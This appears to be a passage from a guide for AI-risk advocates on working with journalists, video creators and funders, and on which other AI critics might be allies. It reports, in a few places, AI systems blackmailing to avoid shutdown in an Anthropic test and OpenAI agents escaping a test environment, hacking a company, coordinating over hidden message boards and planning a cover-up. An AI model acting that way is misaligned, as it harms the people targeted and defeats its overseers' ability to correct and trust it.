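- Never describe violence as a natural or proper response, even as a joke or a hypothetical. The Center for AI Safety lost its new spokesman over a podcast clip, and his later explanation couldn't undo it.

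## Working with journalists, commentators and video creators

No way of reaching the public gives a campaign a large audience, control of the message and the audience's trust all at once. A group that makes its own videos controls every word, but hardly anyone may watch them. A newspaper reporter reaches many more people, and they believe her partly because no campaign can tell her what to write. Paying a popular video creator can give a campaign a large audience and some control of the message, but it relies on viewers' trust in the creator, and some will feel cheated if they find out about the payment later.

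### Six routes

| Route | Who decides what people hear | Who hears it | What usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | The reporter and her editors | People who follow the news, including officials | The qualifications disappear, or the headline outruns the story |
| Opinion column | The writer, although an editor normally writes the headline | Readers who already care about politics | Critics quote one sentence and ignore the rest |
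| Interview or podcast | The host chooses the questions and the guest chooses the answers | The host's regular audience, often for an hour | A careless remark spreads as a clip |
| Documentary | The director, in the editing room | People willing to give it an evening | The film takes years to make, and interest fades soon after release |
| Sponsored video | The sponsor and the creator, under a contract | Fans who came for something else | Viewers resent the payment or skip the sponsor's part |
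| Creator's own video | The creator, with one eye on what gets clicks | Fans, plus anyone the platform recommends it to | The title promises more than the evidence supports |

News reports can change what people talk about, at least for a few days. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to let the researchers choose at random when groups of outlets would publish stories on a subject such as immigration. In a 2017 paper, they reported that over the following week the stories produced extra social media posts on the subject equal to about 63% of a normal day's total. This is good evidence that news stories draw attention to a subject, but people can post about a subject without worrying about it.

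Opinion columns can change minds too. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) randomly assigned thousands of people to read a newspaper opinion piece or nothing. Readers moved towards the writer's view, and much of the change lasted at least a month. The researchers estimated that changing one mind cost between 50 cents and $3. However, their participants had agreed to take part in a study, while most people who see a column about AI can skip it.

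Interviews suit an argument that takes more than a minute to explain. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, practised by talking to strangers in bars and airports. He told a room of video creators in Berkeley that technical terms such as "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to these strangers, but that "I think we might all die" made them want to hear more. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the event. Unlike a stranger in a bar, someone who sees only a ten-second clip can't ask Ladish what he means. John Sherman lost his job at the Center for AI Safety because of podcast clips.

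### The AI Doc

Ladish also appears in the trailer for *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 film by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, was about to become a father. He asked people who expect disaster from AI and people who expect wonders what sort of world his child would live in. That personal question gives viewers a way into the subject. Advocates could make their case in the film but had no control over it, and its title is a joke about not choosing between hope and doom.

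By April the trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That count is weak evidence of how many people saw the film, let alone what they thought of it.

Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* is the best guide to what such a film might achieve. The economist Grant Jacobsen found that in the two months after its release, purchases of carbon offsets rose by about 50% in areas near cinemas that showed it, compared with other areas. He found little sign that the effect lasted. A film can apparently get people to act, but a campaign needs to have an action ready for them when the film opens. Gore's viewers could buy an offset by themselves in five minutes, while people worried about AI have no equally easy step to take.

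### Borrowing an audience

ControlAI, the group that briefed British lawmakers, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

Some of those viewers would have watched SciShow whatever the topic, which makes it attractive to a campaign that wants to reach people who have never heard the argument. Fortune (2026) cites a Pew finding that 84% of American adults use YouTube. Pew found in 2024 that about a fifth of American adults, and 37% of those under 30, regularly get news from influencers.

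The Future of Life Institute has a programme that funds such work. It had paid for 30 projects by April and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship trains experienced creators for eight weeks, during which they must devote 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society, whether automation at work or catastrophe. Its co-founder, Akshyae Singh, told Transformer that AI safety people rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it works.

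The rule sets the subject but leaves the opinion to the creator, and funders shouldn't want much more control than that. The fellowship's main advantage is probably the range of people it recruits. One of the dozen or so fellows, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya, lived mostly in London, and makes TikTok videos about AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70% women. Few of her viewers would come across a channel about superintelligence.

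A sponsor can't buy a creator's agreement and shouldn't try to. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, said after the sponsored episode that he leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", while taking other views seriously. That might disappoint a sponsor, but viewers who know that Green says what he thinks have more reason to listen when he calls something worrying.

Organizations that sponsor a creator are exposed to that creator's controversies. In August 2026 Green faced a backlash over his own use of AI. Cobb (2026), in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*, reports that many other creators then reconsidered theirs. The backlash was unrelated to extinction risk, but a sponsor that depends on one presenter can lose months of work to a similar controversy, so it is safer to work with several smaller creators than with one star.

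Creators who cover the subject without a sponsor can also face pressure to use sensational titles. Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video eventually got 10 million views.

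Spartz based the murder on a detail in Anthropic's paper, probably an artificial scenario in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. But no AI had murdered anyone, and the researchers had designed the tests to give the models few acceptable options. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article on who manufactures anxiety about AI, complains that headlines and short videos repeated a 96% blackmail rate from the same research without mentioning those conditions. A viewer who later learns about them may decide that the whole subject is clickbait. A title such as "Would an AI let someone die to stay switched on?" might have attracted fewer people, but it would still have seemed fair to viewers who learned how the tests were designed.

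### What a dollar of attention buys

The main published estimate of what these videos achieve comes from Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants for Manifund, which has funded several of the channels, so he isn't a disinterested judge, though he published his spreadsheet and invited people to change it. His formula for the value of a video is:

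views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. The last three are weights he chose for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message compared with Robert Miles's videos (he was one of the earliest AI safety YouTubers), and how close that message is to the one the funder wants to convey. Dividing the result by the cost gives "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. Good channels score between 150 and 300.

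Miles's own channel is a good example of how much the weights matter. Abramovitch estimated about 31.6 million minutes of viewing over ten years, at a cost of about $1 million:

31.6 million ÷ $1 million ≈ 32 minutes per dollar

He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, partly because a few people told him that the videos had led them into AI safety careers. That weight alone raises the figure from 32 minutes to about 380. Anyone who cares about the general public, and so counts every viewer equally, should use the 32-minute figure.

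The comparison with advertising also makes the video creators' advantage look far larger than it is. Abramovitch calculates that a YouTube advert costs about 3 cents for 15 seconds, or 12 cents a minute, which is about 8 minutes per dollar. That is a plain count of minutes, while the scores of 150 to 300 include the weights. On plain minutes, Miles's channel beats the adverts by about four to one, even before counting the cost of making the advert.

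Some of the data were wrong as well. One creator replied that his short videos should have scored 389 instead of 18, because Abramovitch had undercounted the minutes and overstated the cost threefold. He also thought the Future of Life Institute's podcast had about 1 million views, not 17 million, and reported that his own most popular podcasts kept people for about 12% of their length, not the 33% Abramovitch had assumed. Errors of this size could reorder the whole ranking. Mox, a San Francisco venue, nevertheless used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a paid fellowship for creators.

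Even perfect data would measure only watching, as a reader posting as lucia 1 objected. The reader suggested tracing the whole chain, from money to video to reach to some change in the world. Suppose a sponsor pays $50,000 for a 12-minute video. It gets 1 million views from 900,000 different people, and the average view lasts 4 minutes, a third of the video. That makes 4 million viewer-minutes, or 80 per dollar.

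- If 3% of them start to worry about losing control of AI, and half of those still worry a month later, the video has changed 13,500 minds at about $3.70 each.
- If only one in a thousand starts to worry, and half of those keep worrying, it has changed 450 minds at about $111 each.

The score is 80 either way. A minute watched by a fan who has already seen forty videos about AI also counts the same as a minute watched by a newcomer, although the newcomer's first minute probably matters more than the fan's thousandth. A funder can fairly use viewer-minutes to find out which of two similar videos is wasting money. To find out whether either video works, the funder has to survey people who saw it and similar people who didn't.

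### Team Human

The biggest attempt so far to use creators began in autumn 2026 with Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a statement for the public to sign. It begins, "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it," and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Team Human wants governments to track advanced AI chips as they track nuclear materials, and to set up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

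Its creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos, has 83 million, and the animation studio Kurzgesagt has nearly 26 million. The number of people is lower than the total, because many subscribe to several of these channels. Some of the largest channels are popular with children, who can't vote.

Subscribing to a channel doesn't mean agreeing with its petition, either. A lawmaker would ask how many people signed, but the campaign's front page advertises the subscriber total instead.

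The earlier #TeamWater campaign gives some idea of what creators can do. Rober and the YouTube star MrBeast recruited thousands of creators and raised over $40 million for clean water in 31 days, according to YouTube. This was an excellent result for the charity, though the participating channels had over 3 billion subscribers, so the campaign raised little more than a cent per subscriber. Donors to #TeamWater also knew what their money would buy, whereas Team Human signatures will have an effect only if several governments act on them.

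The Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the issue of the Center's newsletter that announced the launch, calls Team Human "a public movement", while the campaign's site describes it as led by creators. Both may be true. But after the accusations of astroturfing over Humans First, the Center would be wise to publish, before an opponent asks, what it spends on Team Human and whether it pays any of the creators.

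The creators gave different reasons for signing. Joseph's Machines cited the AI agents that broke out of their test environment and hacked a company. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation, and Lindsay Nikole signed "to protect the environment". Viewers who follow them in signing will have similarly mixed motives, so a large number of signatures would be better evidence of unease about AI than of demand for a treaty.

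### How to help a reporter

A reporter with a deadline needs facts she can check and people who will answer the phone. She doesn't need a frame for her story, and is likely to resent being given one. An advocate can help in several ways without trying to steer what she writes:

- *Facts she can check.* Send the original document, with the page number, and separate what happened from what you think it means. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems" is a fact. "The next generation could break out for good" is an inference, and she should know whose it is.
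- *People who disagree with you.* Offer the name of a serious researcher who thinks you are wrong. She will probably find one anyway, and yours may be better than the one she would have found at five o'clock.
- *Terms of attribution.* Agree on these before saying anything sensitive. "On the record" normally means that she can quote you by name. "On background" means that she can use your words under an agreed description, such as "a former employee". "Off the record" means that she can't publish them. Reporters use the last two terms differently, so spell out what you mean. Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement should talk to a lawyer first.
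- *Corrections.* Ask for them only when a fact is wrong, and quote the evidence. Point out errors that help your side too.

The Deseret News column made a factual error when it described the AI employees' letter as a request to slow down now. One email quoting the letter would have been a reasonable response. It is harder to judge the Post story's statement that most AI experts in academia and industry see "no scientific support" for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. An advocate could cite the median estimate of 5% from Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, but the survey didn't cover whether the danger was imminent, so the case for a correction isn't clear. It would be better to send the reporter the survey, with its exact wording, for her next story.

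A journalist will usually end the relationship with a source who asks to approve her draft or who offers an interview only if she leaves out a critic. She is right to do so, because readers would trust the story less if they knew.

### Who is paying?

In September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder told her YouTube audience that a lobbying organisation had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would kill everyone. By her account, it wouldn't say who was paying. According to Huxiu, the script was already written and specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused. Nobody has shown who was behind the offer, so it is unfair to blame any particular group. But this is a very bad way to spread the argument, because it would have hidden the funder and had her act out scripted fear.

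Her complaint covered both sides, and both have a lot of money. According to Huxiu, the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on a campaign that advertised in key states, using a mother's account of her child's suicide. A public relations firm sought builders, teachers, parents and veterans to appear in videos for Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation. On the other side, Build American AI, which opposes strict regulation, paid creators $5,000 for an optimistic post and is linked to more than $140 million in political money.

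The industry's side seems to have hidden more of its payments to influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identifies over 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts disclosed no payment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies. It infers many of the payments from patterns in the posts, but has published its data so others can check.

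Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and civil rights, told the Post that the money pouring into both camps has polarised the field. As a result, she said, officials now see AI safety as a side to join or oppose, while present harms to civil rights get too little attention. Disclosing funding doesn't resolve her concern, because openly declared money can be just as polarising.

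A campaign that pays for a video should disclose it, even though marketing research generally finds that people trust a message a little less when they know that someone paid for it. American law requires disclosure when a creator promotes a product for money, but the rules on paid political opinion are much looser, so a campaign could often avoid disclosing its payment. If a video says "ControlAI paid for this video, and it wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence," viewers can take that into account, and opponents can't credibly accuse the campaign of hiding its influence. Kurzgesagt follows roughly this practice when it names the Red Cross as its partner on a film about a nuclear attack on a city. A contract should also let the creator write the script and disagree with the sponsor.

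### Donors who pay for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds fellowships for reporters to cover AI in newsrooms that have included Time and NBC News, and it publishes the AI news outlet Transformer. Its donors have included Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds AI safety groups. Critics of the AI safety movement see a network of wealthy donors buying the coverage it wants. The investor Marc Andreessen has more broadly dismissed efforts to publicise AI risks as "propaganda" fuelled by "unaccountable dark money".

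Tarbell replies that it names its funders, that they have no say over stories, and that each newsroom edits its own fellows' work. These protections are real, and the arrangement isn't unusual, since foundations also pay for a good deal of reporting on climate and global health. But funding can still affect coverage. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed journalists and funders for a 2019 study of foundation-backed news and found that foundations hadn't tried to dictate content, but their money led journalists to produce more long articles on the subjects the foundations cared about.

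The same thing probably happens with AI. A newsroom that gets a free reporter to cover AI will run more stories about it, and a donor who fears extinction might be pleased with that even if half the stories are sceptical. If every article by a fellow carries a note about the funding, readers can judge for themselves. Newsrooms should also disclose money from AI companies, as the Post did when it mentioned its content partnership with OpenAI in the story about creators.

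An advocacy group should keep well away from the fellows. If it shares a donor with a reporter, it should say so when it contacts her.

### How much doom belongs in the news?

Doom was a minor theme for most of the history of AI coverage. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of New York Times articles up to 2016 and found consistently more optimism than pessimism, although worry about losing control of AI had been growing. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford examined British coverage from 2018 and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products and announcements.

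ChatGPT changed that. Igor Ryazanov and colleagues analysed 5,846 articles from the year around its launch and found that coverage rose tenfold and writers linked AI with danger more often than before. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied 671 British headlines from early 2023 and found that impending danger was a leading theme. "Danger" in these studies is much broader than extinction, and both stop in 2023, so they don't show how much of today's coverage is about existential risk. Two people could estimate that without much difficulty by reading 500 randomly chosen articles. If 10% were about extinction, the margin of error would be under 3 percentage points.

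Advocates who want more such coverage can point out that few people think of AI when asked what might cause human extinction, even though many AI researchers take the possibility seriously. Editors would cover a 5% chance of a deadly pandemic. They also can't leave coverage of human extinction until after it happens.

The case for less coverage of existential risk is that a prediction isn't news, and that repeating it can wear readers out and give AI companies free advertising. Space is also limited, so an editor who puts superintelligence on the front page has to leave something else off. Hoes and Gilardi's reassuring result about present harms doesn't address this, because they studied readers rather than editors.

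Tying the subject to events answers most of these objections. From August to October 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described dangers through dated, documented events: an escape from a test environment, cyberattacks and a resignation. Reporters could check what had happened and ask several experts what it implied. Axios covered the employees' letter this way in July, linking growing support for a slowdown to that summer's unsettling leaps in what AI could do. An event also gives doubtful readers something to consider besides an expert's opinion.

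The weakness of this approach is that events don't arrive in proportion to the risk. A quiet year wouldn't mean that AI had become safer, and a dramatic hack might have a dull explanation. Coverage should therefore also include an occasional long article that sets out the whole argument and its best critics' objections. But a story about students cheating with AI doesn't need a paragraph on extinction, while a story about AI agents that attacked a company without being told to is incomplete unless someone in it discusses what more capable agents might do.

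### Who people believe

Most claims about the best messenger for AI risk are opinions, some of them well informed. John Sherman, for example, told Transformer that the movement should build "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. His advice is sensible and he has done this work, but he offered no test of it. The obvious test is to give large random groups the same warning about AI and change only the speaker's name and job.

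Research on other subjects does show that the source matters, at least at first. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, about whether an atomic submarine was practical, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*. Across all the articles, about 23% of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, and about 7% when they didn't. A month later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the argument and forgot who had made it. A campaign for lasting public understanding should therefore probably put more effort into its explanation than into choosing a spokesman.

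Americans trust *scientists* much more than business leaders. In a 2024 Pew survey, 76% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. But people who trust scientists aren't necessarily persuaded by their estimates. Of the arguments AI Impacts tested, the one from expert opinion did worst.

*People who left the companies* gave something up, which makes it harder to accuse them of trying to sell something. Ladish and Jacob Coxon both benefit from this. A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues supports the general idea, finding that a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, against his own interest. The case of current employees is less clear-cut. Axios reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter some of them signed. The signers may have meant every word,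 but they weren't simply defying their bosses.

Executives did badly with conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, and plenty of people on the left distrust them too. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) quotes the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, who says the public can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but should believe them that the technology is dangerous. That position is reasonable, and an advocate can quote Dario Amodei as evidence that the industry has been warned without asking anybody to admire him.

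Some indirect evidence suggests that *neighbours* can be persuasive. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people in Miami for at least three months. Canvassers succeeded whether or not they were transgender, so the kind of conversation may have mattered more than who was having it. The canvassers listened and asked people about their own experiences, so a neighbour who just reads out a leaflet about superintelligence shouldn't expect the same result.

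Messengers from an audience's own side may also help. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested climate adverts aimed at Republicans in two congressional districts. The speakers included a former Republican congressman, an evangelical scientist and a retired general. Republicans in those districts became several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is happening and harmful. The researchers didn't run the same adverts with liberal speakers, so it's unclear how much of the change was due to the choice of speakers.

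*Clergy* can reach people who would never watch a video about AI, but their authority has limits. In a late 2024 Gallup poll, only 30% of Americans rated the honesty of clergy highly. Nan Li and colleagues found that conservative Catholics who had heard of Pope Francis's 2015 letter on climate change tended to see him as less credible on the subject instead of becoming more concerned about it. Human dignity is a familiar subject for a priest and his congregation, so he can talk about how AI affects it, but he is probably the wrong person to explain how developers train a language model.

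## What AI's other critics believe, and which could be allies

Most public critics of AI don't expect it to kill everyone, and some of the best known think talk of extinction is a sales pitch. Many could still be allies on liability, disclosure and outside testing, because those rules make sense whether AI is dangerously capable or just badly made. An emergency halt to AI development is much harder to agree on, since a critic who thinks AI is weak has no reason to believe there is an emergency.

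Many people belong to more than one of the groups below, and each group has its own disagreements.

| Critics | What they think AI can do | Whom they blame | What they want | What they say about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars of bias and labour | Produce plausible but unreliable text and images | Companies that build AI and institutions that use it | Enforcement of existing law, and more power for workers | A fantasy that helps the companies |
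| Critics who think AI is oversold | Much less than its makers claim | Executives, investors and credulous journalists | Honest claims; in Gary Marcus's case, a boycott and a pause | Very unlikely, though Marcus fears other catastrophes |
| Unions and artists | Replace or cheapen their work | Employers, and companies that train on their work | A say in how employers use AI, and consent and payment for training data | Usually nothing, though some have backed laws on catastrophic risk |
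| Parents and child-safety groups | Manipulate children and win their trust | Companies that design chatbots to keep users engaged | Age limits, testing and liability | Usually nothing |
| Opponents of data centres | Opinions vary, and the campaign doesn't depend on them | Technology companies and secretive officials | Local consent and moratoria | Usually nothing |
| Religious bodies | Imitate human thought without understanding | People who put profit or power above human dignity | Human responsibility, especially for weapons | The Vatican takes the possibility seriously |
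| Left-wing populists | Replace millions of workers and perhaps escape control | Billionaires | Shared gains, and a pause | Bernie Sanders calls it a real threat |
| Right-wing populists | Replace workers, harm children and perhaps escape control | Technology companies and their friends in government | Protection for children, and state laws | Steve Bannon has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence |

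### Scholars of bias and labour

The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that AI companies build unreliable products from other people's work, and that people with little power suffer most of the harm. Bender is at the University of Washington, and Hanna is at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models.

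Some of AI's other critics think AI can do much less than safety advocates believe. Bender and Hanna (2026) describe AI agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. Bender also objects to the term "AI". She told National Geographic that companies use it to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

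Gebru's main complaint is that talk of AI "going rogue" excuses its makers from responsibility. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a September interview with WIRED, part of which Moskovitz (2026) posted on Mastodon. She said that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly, and that builders need permits.

A safety advocate can agree with nearly all of this, and permits for building AI would go further than most laws that advocates have proposed. The comparison with bridges fails in one respect, because an AI system can try to evade its inspectors. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes how some 1,200 OpenAI agents used secret message boards they had built to plan the attack on Hugging Face and then a cover-up. OpenAI is still responsible for what its agents did, but AI inspectors would have to test for this kind of behaviour, which bridge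 inspectors don't.

Bender and Hanna don't want an alliance. Their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, said that progressives who join with safety advocates have fallen for the "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy". She also objected to the money that effective altruists, who fund much of AI safety, are spending on congressional primaries. Inviting these critics to a conference is unlikely to change their minds.

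Cooperation on a particular measure is more realistic. A report from Sanders's Senate committee predicted that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney, 2025), published in Bender and Hanna's newsletter, attacked the report for relying on ChatGPT's analysis and ignoring workers, but supported its proposals for a 32-hour week and a tax on robots. If the newsletter can support proposals from a report it attacks, it could presumably support a good liability law that safety advocates also support.

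### Critics who think AI is oversold

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, agrees with safety advocates more often than his reputation suggests. In September 2026 he called for a public boycott of generative AI and a pause in building AI that people can't trust. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) writes, "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high." He doubts that machines could kill everyone, because humans are spread across the planet and would fight back. But he fears AI-designed pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on vital infrastructure.

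Marcus thinks AI is dangerous because it is unreliable and people are giving it too much power, not because it is too clever. He opposes a permanent ban on superintelligence but wants a deal with China, an idea that most people who call AI overhyped would find odd.

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology business, has long argued that generative AI is a financial bubble and that its products don't justify their cost. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, similarly warns of a crisis caused by people overestimating AI. Such critics might support rules that force companies to prove their claims, but they have little reason to back a treaty on superintelligence.

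Zitron and Marcus also reacted differently to Jacob Coxon. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) links to a post by Zitron for the claim that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks. Marcus called some attacks on Coxon's record lies, and pointed out that Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI. His short stay at Anthropic is a fair reason to doubt what he knows about that company, but not what he learned at OpenAI.

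The belief that AI is weak is harder to defend now than it was in 2023. Marcus's claim that AI is unreliable has held up better. The summer's hacks support it, since the agents were capable enough to break into other companies and did so without being asked.

### Unions, artists and parents

Unions mostly want a say in how employers use AI. In April 2026, newsroom workers at ProPublica held a 24-hour strike after managers refused to rule out layoffs related to AI, according to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna's newsletter. A union can want protection from such layoffs even if AI does the work badly, because an employer can still replace people with it.

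Artists want AI companies to ask permission and pay before training on their work. Some have also supported laws that wouldn't protect their incomes. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, and more than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed the bill, but the campaign is good evidence that people with jobs to protect will sometimes support a law meant to prevent catastrophe.

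Parents' groups already believe that AI can influence people. Megan Garcia blames a company's design choices for what happened to her son, and her demands for testing and liability would suit safety advocates well. She agreed to speak at the Future of Life Institute's assembly, so she is willing to share a stage with people worried about extinction, but this doesn't show how likely she thinks extinction is.

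Child-safety groups can also reach agreements with AI companies. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, combined its proposed California ballot measure on chatbots with a rival one from OpenAI. That was reasonable if the result protected children. An AI safety group that counted on the organization to keep fighting OpenAI over superintelligence would have misunderstood Common Sense Media's goals.

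### Opponents of data centres

Opponents of data centres are probably the largest group. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power station. Waging Nonviolence reports that more than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition, and that the New York State Assembly has passed what could become the first statewide moratorium. People most often object to the use of water, energy and land, to noise and pollution, and to not being consulted.

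In Apex, North Carolina, teachers, parents and IT professionals joined to defeat a data centre. Secrecy makes opponents of data centres angrier. Officials in Zeewolde, the Dutch town that fought off a Meta data centre, had negotiated with the company for two years while keeping its name out of public records. These campaigners would make good allies for a law requiring companies to disclose what they are building and what they plan to train there.

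Ireland shows why campaigners against data centres may be poor allies for a lasting halt. Data centres used 23% of the country's electricity last year. Campaigners had united behind a moratorium bill, but the pause came from the grid operator, which stopped new data centre connections around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. Because nobody had voted for the pause, the campaigners had no political victory to defend when it lapsed in December 2025. A pause in AI development that depended on a shortage of power could end the same way once someone built more power stations.

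### Religious bodies and populists

*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, says that machines only imitate human intelligence and that people remain responsible for how they use them. In a passage about autonomous weapons, it mentions researchers' fear of an "existential risk" and calls for serious attention to the danger. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, has said he chose his name partly because AI is bringing a new industrial revolution, like the one Leo XIII responded to in 1891. Churches can therefore support human control of AI for their own reasons, but a bishop's support for banning autonomous weapons doesn't imply support for banning superintelligence.

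Sanders comes closest to the safety advocates' view. "We're not against AI," he said in February, according to Reason (2026), adding that it should improve life for everyone, not just make the very rich richer. By spring he was hosting a panel on extinction and comparing AI to "a runaway train with no brakes". Others on the left disagree with him. In the same week of September that Futrelle told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and regulate aggressively, *Jacobin* called warnings of doom a sales pitch.

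Populists on the right often share Sanders's distrust of technology companies but not his economics. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Soon afterwards they introduced another to keep companion chatbots away from children. Hawley is evidence that a politician can hold both concerns without treating one as a pretext for the other. His supporters may be less willing to accept an international inspectorate, since many of them distrust international bodies.

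### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Two accusations explain much of the hostility between safety advocates and other critics. The first, the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial published in June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and unconstructive. Hanna and Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. They cited wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as existing dangers, and accused companies of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary ones.

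*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

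| Study | Date and participants | Effect of extinction headlines on views of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024, 3,000 Americans | AI seemed more capable of causing them: +0.18 on a five-point scale |
| 2 | May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Their impact seemed smaller: −0.42 on a ten-point scale (adjusted p = 0.051) |
| 3 | June 2024, 4,800 Americans | No clear change in their impact: +0.11 on a ten-point scale |

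The headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Only the −0.42 in Study 2 suggests a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes a false positive more likely, and after they adjusted for this, the result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold. Study 3 didn't find the same fall, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. So a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, but the experiments can't rule out a small one.

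They also can't show what happens when a newspaper runs a story on superintelligence instead of one on wrongful arrests. Reading about extinction probably doesn't make people care less about bias, but they can't care about a case they never hear of.

Hoes and Gilardi also didn't measure money or lawmakers' time, which are different from public concern. The record from 2023 is mixed. Joe Biden's executive order that October covered bias, privacy, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. By Bender's own account, only one of the nine AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer held that year was entirely about doom. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk. In the same month, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Nobody knows how much that work would have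 received without the extinction statement, so critics who fear for their funding could still be right.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the editors made a basic mistake about risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction needs much better evidence than someone who wants to investigate it.

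Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that rubber seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch. For AI, he suggests commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude guide to the most risk anyone should accept.

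Price says the principle has to rely on expert judgement, so that people can't demand attention just by inventing a big enough disaster, and that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5%, which contradicts Maréchal's claim on the podcast that there is an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the extinction argument is nonsense.

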